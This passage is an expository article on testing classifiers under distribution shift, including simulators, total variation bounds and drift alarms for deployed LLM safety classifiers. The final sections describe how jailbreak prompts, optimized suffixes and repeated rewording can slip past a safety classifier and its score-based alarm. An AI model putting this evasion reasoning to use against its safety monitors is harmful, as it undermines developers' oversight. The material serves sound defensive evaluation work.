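|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points |
| With about 10 times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| With adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| With two kinds of altered training images | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

The fourth row combines AugMix, which applies random mixtures of simple edits, with DeepAugment, the researchers' own method. DeepAugment passes each image through an image-processing network while randomly altering that network's weights and internal signals. Together they cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points and barely raised the error on photographs. Adversarial training produced the smallest gap, but only because it made the network much worse on photographs.

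The same approach helped little on another natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize 20 types of business from street-level photographs taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada. When they tested the classifiers on French shop fronts, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the altered training sets reduced them much. Changing the year or the camera affected error rates much less.

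One explanation for both results is that renditions mainly change textures, as do the altered training images, whereas French shop fronts differ in their architecture. Taori and colleagues later analysed ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for AugMix combined with DeepAugment. The two groups therefore agree about this dataset, and differ more over how far to generalize from any one natural shift.

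Natural test sets also reflect choices by the people who assemble them. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 11–14 points lower than on the original test set, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate that the drop is 3.6 points after correcting for biases in how its creators selected images. In the more recent naive Bayes experiments, global robustness did well on the synthetic problem but poorly on real data, which is another reason not to rely on a single shift.

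### Why accuracies often follow a line

On ImageNetV2, the fit through the standard classifiers was almost perfect, with an R² of 1.00 after rounding. The definition of accuracy doesn't require this. The earlier Gaussian theorem explains such a trend for linear classifiers. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, give an explanation for any kind of classifier, based on how much the classifiers' errors overlap.

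Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right on every case that a weaker one gets right. The cases then fall into four groups:

- 60% that all three classifiers get right;
- 10% that only the two better ones get right;
- 10% that only the best one gets right;
- 20% that all three get wrong.

If a shift grows or shrinks each of the two 10% groups by at most a fifth, each step in accuracy from one classifier to the next is between 8 and 12 points instead of 10. The middle classifier can then be at most 2 points from the straight line through the other two. A change in the first group's size moves all three accuracies by the same amount, so it doesn't affect this distance.

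The argument depends on both the ordering of the classifiers and a limit on the shift. With perfect ordering but no limit, the accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle classifier 20 points above the line. In another of Mania and Sra's examples, the shift is no larger than the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the classifiers make errors independently. The accuracies then become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, and the middle classifier is 16 points below the line.

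Real image classifiers come close to the ordering condition. Mania and Sra compared 66 of them on ImageNet. In every pair, the less accurate classifier was right where the more accurate one was wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs on fewer than 5%. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the groups shrank by up to 31% or grew by up to 38%, with an extra allowance of less than one percentage point for very small groups. With perfect ordering, these limits would keep the middle classifier in the example within 5.5 points of the line. The actual points were much closer, so the theory explains why there is a trend better than it explains how tight the trend is.

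An evaluator can use such a line to predict how a new classifier will perform after a shift, but first has to fit the line by testing several older classifiers on labelled shifted data. The prediction may fail for a classifier trained in a very different way from the older ones, because its errors may not overlap with theirs. The line predicts only overall accuracy, which can be high even when a classifier misses many cases of a rare but dangerous class.

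### Generated images with an adjustable shift

Natural datasets don't come in graded steps, so it is hard to study how accuracy depends on the size of a shift. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, created graded shifts with EDM, an image generator that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. They generated imitations of CIFAR-10 and of ten ImageNet classes, drawing training images from one region of codes and test images from another. One type of shift moves the region, a second enlarges it, and a third increases the spread of the codes.

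All the classifiers trained on the original region lost accuracy as the shift grew, although people would hardly notice the change in the images. The drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to the average distance between a shifted image and the nearest training image. Adding random edits to the training images reduced the drop, but accuracy still fell by about 10 points.

Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference. Drawing training images from the whole range of codes removed the loss entirely, but then the test region was no longer new to the classifier. Taori and colleagues had also found that more data of the same kind was not enough, since using more images per class raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

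In the first type of shift, rotating the target direction by 5° leaves hardly any overlap between the old and new distributions of codes. According to the formulas in Friedman and Chowers's appendix, each code is the midpoint between a random direction and a fixed target direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the target, so the midpoints form a thin ring about 45° from the target. Moving the target by 5° moves the ring by about 4.8 standard deviations, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is then at least 0.98. Friedman and Chowers illustrate this shift as a hemisphere rotating on a sphere, which makes it look much smaller, because a hemisphere rotated by 5° still shares 97% of its area with the old one.

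The generator assigns a different image to every code, so the images have the same total variation distance as the codes. An evaluator who knows how to produce a shift can therefore calculate its size, even without a formula for the images. But the accuracies are still sampled, and Friedman and Chowers tested only generated images. As with the flow-generated animal faces, the classifiers may respond to details that real photographs don't have.

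### A simulator and physical objects

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulator to look for specific classifier failures that someone can then check in the real world. The user supplies 3D models of objects and chooses what to vary, such as the viewing angle, distance, background or surface texture. 3DB renders scenes with different combinations of these settings, runs the classifier on each scene and reports where it fails.

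The researchers tested a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 69.8% on ImageNet, using models of objects from 16 classes. Some failures involved a single setting. Giving objects the skin of an animal such as a zebra or crocodile reduced accuracy by 90–95% on images the classifier had previously got right. Other failures appeared only when settings were combined. The classifier usually recognized an orange at double size, but not in front of one brightly lit mountain scene, a failure that testing size and background separately would have missed.

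They also rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities, where mugs are more common. This seems to contradict the idea that classifiers rely on familiar surroundings. The researchers found that busier backgrounds, measured by the number of edges in the image, led to more errors, which is a simpler explanation.

Average accuracy in the simulator depends on how the user chooses the scenes. If 3DB uses all viewing angles equally often, views of a mug from below count as much as views from the side, even though people photograph mugs from below less often. Accuracy also depends on the object models. On a plain white background, the classifier recognized the simulated bowl only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% of the ImageNet photographs of bowls. For baseballs, the figures were 100% and 66%. A single simulated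 bowl can't represent the variety of real ones, so these accuracies are not good estimates of accuracy on photographs.

Leclerc and colleagues claim only that the weaknesses they found in simulation correspond to failures on physical objects. If each simulated scene has a physical copy, the natural measure is the agreement rate, or how often the classifier is right on both or wrong on both. This rate should be compared with the rate expected if the two results were unrelated. If the classifier is right half the time in each setting, unrelated results would agree 50% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time in each, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. An agreement rate of 80% would therefore be strong evidence of correspondence in the first case and no evidence in the second.

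### What total variation distance guarantees

A general bound connects accuracy in a simulator with accuracy in the real world. Because "the classifier is right" is one of the events that total variation distance covers,

|accuracy in simulation − accuracy in reality| ≤ total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.05 and simulated accuracy is 90%, real accuracy is between 85% and 95%. This bound holds for every classifier and every type of shift.

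A small distance between simulation and reality limits the drop in overall accuracy much more tightly than the drop in accuracy on a rare class. Suppose 1% of cases have a dangerous disease, both in simulation and in reality. A distance of 0.01 is enough for the classifier to find every one of these cases in simulation and miss every one in reality, though its overall accuracy would fall by just one percentage point.

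The distance covers labels as well as inputs, and for images nobody can calculate it directly. Evaluators can instead train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell which of the two distributions an input came from. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, prove how its accuracy relates to the distance. Suppose half the inputs come from each distribution, and the discriminator assigns the inputs in region A to the first. Its accuracy is

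½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)).

P(A) − Q(A) is at most the total variation distance between the input distributions, and the best choice of A attains it. Twice the amount by which the discriminator's accuracy exceeds 50% is therefore a lower bound on that distance.

Lu and colleagues applied this to recordings of road tests in which another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car. Each comparison used a single version of the driving software. The discriminator told recordings from different weeks apart with 53.3% accuracy, which gives a lower bound of about 0.07. It told recordings from different regions apart more easily, with 66.5% accuracy and a lower bound of 0.33. All the recordings were real, and the researchers leave the comparison between simulation and reality to future work.

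The true distances could be much larger. The discriminator received only a 64-number summary of each recording, so it could not use anything the summary left out, and it may not have made the best use of those numbers. An accuracy of 50% would mean only that this discriminator failed to distinguish two datasets, whose distributions could still differ.

One of the paper's synthetic tests shows that the difference between a lower bound and the true distance matters. The original distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians, and the shifted one replaces 10% of it with a narrow peak around 2. The discriminator's accuracy of 53.1% gives a lower bound of 0.062, while numerical integration gives a true distance of about 0.096. Lu and colleagues also measured the share of values above 1.5. Calculated from the Gaussian formula, this share is 34.6% before the shift and 41.2% after it, and the exact difference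 is 6.5 points. An evaluator who mistook 0.062 for the distance would have wrongly concluded that no probability could change by more than 6.2 points.

If a discriminator separates simulated from real images 95% of the time, the distance is at least 0.90. At a distance of exactly 0.90, a classifier with 95% accuracy on simulated images must have at least 5% accuracy on real ones. A larger distance would allow real accuracy to be even lower.

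### Good agreement despite a large distance

A shift may be unrelated to the classifier's errors, as in the four-cell problem. For example, a discriminator might distinguish simulated images by their unusually clean edges, even though those edges don't affect the classifier's predictions.

An extension of the one-feature Gaussian problem shows both possibilities. It adds 120 independent features that carry no information about the label, each averaging 0.3 standard deviations higher in reality than in simulation. The best discriminator combines these small differences and is right 95% of the time, so the distance is 0.90. The table shows two classifiers that give the original feature a weight of 1.

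| Weight on each added feature | Accuracy in simulation | Accuracy in reality | Recall on negatives in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | 81.0% | 61.7% | 24.1% |

The shift does not affect the first classifier. The second loses 19 points because the small differences all push its score in the same direction, and it mislabels three-quarters of the negatives as positive. The discriminator gives the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires labels from the real distribution or knowledge of how the classifier uses the added features.

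Recreating simulated scenes with physical objects and comparing the results case by case would provide useful evidence. The evaluator should choose the scenes before seeing the real results and include some where the simulator predicts success. If the test includes only predicted failures, a classifier that fails on nearly all real images would seem to confirm the simulator's predictions.

Such a test can be small when the predicted difference is large. Suppose the simulator predicts 90% accuracy from the side and 50% from above. With 50 independent photographs from each angle, the difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so a true difference of 40 points would be easy to detect. Showing that simulated and real accuracy agree to within one point would take thousands of photographs.

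Agreement between simulation and reality on average accuracy is also weaker evidence than agreement on individual scenes. Suppose that out of 100 matched scenes, the classifier is right only in simulation on 12 and right only in reality on 8. The two accuracies differ by 4 points, but the simulated result doesn't match the real one on 20 scenes. That may be acceptable for estimating overall accuracy, but not for deciding which situations are safe.

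Evaluators can sometimes correct for a shift instead of limiting its effect. Lu and colleagues used the discriminator to find groups of road situations that were more common in one week than in another, then reweighted the first week's recordings to match later weeks. Their estimates of how often a drive would be uncomfortable were within 1% of the measured rates in two later weeks. The method assumes that comfort depends on the situation in the same way every week. To apply it to a simulator, evaluators would have to assume that simulated and real drives are equally comfortable in matching situations, which is much of what they are trying to find out.

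### Alarms for safety classifiers

Language-model developers use safety classifiers to flag harmful prompts. Labels for new prompts may arrive late or not at all, so a developer may want an alarm that works without them. Leong (2026) tested an alarm that monitors the classifier's scores for changes, in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*.

The experiment combined four safety classifiers, five types of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The five types of shifted prompt were paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore), real attempts to get around a model's safety rules, harmful requests with suffixes optimized to fool a classifier, and harmful requests inside long harmless texts.

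The alarm compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the run, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Leong set the threshold using 50 runs without a shift. A detection counted only if the alarm sounded after the shift began and did not sound on a matching run of harmless prompts.

By this standard, the alarm detected 694 of the 800 shifts, or 86.8%. The other 106 runs all failed because of false alarms, which sounded before the shift, on the harmless run, or both. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm took an average of 39.7 prompts to sound after the shift, when about 40% of the scores in the window came from shifted prompts. A real shift that affected one prompt in 100 would add only about one such score to the window.

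The published 95% interval for the detection rate, 84.2–88.9%, describes variation between runs. It is calculated as if the runs were independent, although they reuse many of the same prompts. The experiment includes only five kinds of shift, and the interval doesn't describe how the rate would vary across new ones.

Leong warns that the experiment "measures detection of a constructed change in score distribution, not of accuracy degradation". The shifted prompts are mostly harmful, while the earlier ones are harmless. A perfect classifier would score the harmful prompts high and the harmless ones low, which would set off the alarm even though its accuracy stayed at 100%. Conversely, if attackers reword harmful prompts until they score the same as harmless ones, the classifier misses them and the score distribution doesn't change.

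The long texts also show how a constructed shift can differ from its description. The software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. For 200 of the 300 texts, this cut off the harmful request and left only harmless text. The alarm still sounded, but for those 200 texts it was responding to an unusual style of harmless writing.

### People, labels and feedback

Even a perfectly specified Q is fixed, whereas people can adapt to the system they are using. Suppose a safety classifier misses 2% of harmful prompts under Q. Someone who tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 2% chance of getting through, has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance of succeeding at least once, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, because a person can learn from each refusal and change the next prompt. The 2% miss rate is correct for a single prompt drawn from Q, but it doesn't measure how often a determined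 attacker succeeds.

Exact evaluation also takes the labels as given. Reviewers may disagree about whether a prompt is harmful, for instance when it asks how a poison works without saying why. If two panels of reviewers label 10% of prompts differently, a classifier's accuracy can differ by up to 10 percentage points depending on which panel's labels define Q. Calculating both accuracies shows how much the choice of panel matters, but not which panel is right.

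Some predictions change the data that developers collect later. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the classifier blocks 90 of these along with 45 harmless ones. Of the 865 prompts that get through, 10 (1.2%) are harmful. If the developer labels only those 865 and trains the next classifier on them, harmful prompts will seem almost nine times rarer than they are, and the only harmful examples will be ones the old classifier missed.

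In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome that later serves as its label. Suppose a hospital's classifier flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the 80. The other 40 deteriorate, so the classifier's precision seems to be 40%, although 80 of its 100 flags were correct. To evaluate the classifier's effect, the hospital would have to specify what happens to patients with and without treatment, and how doctors respond to the classifier's predictions.
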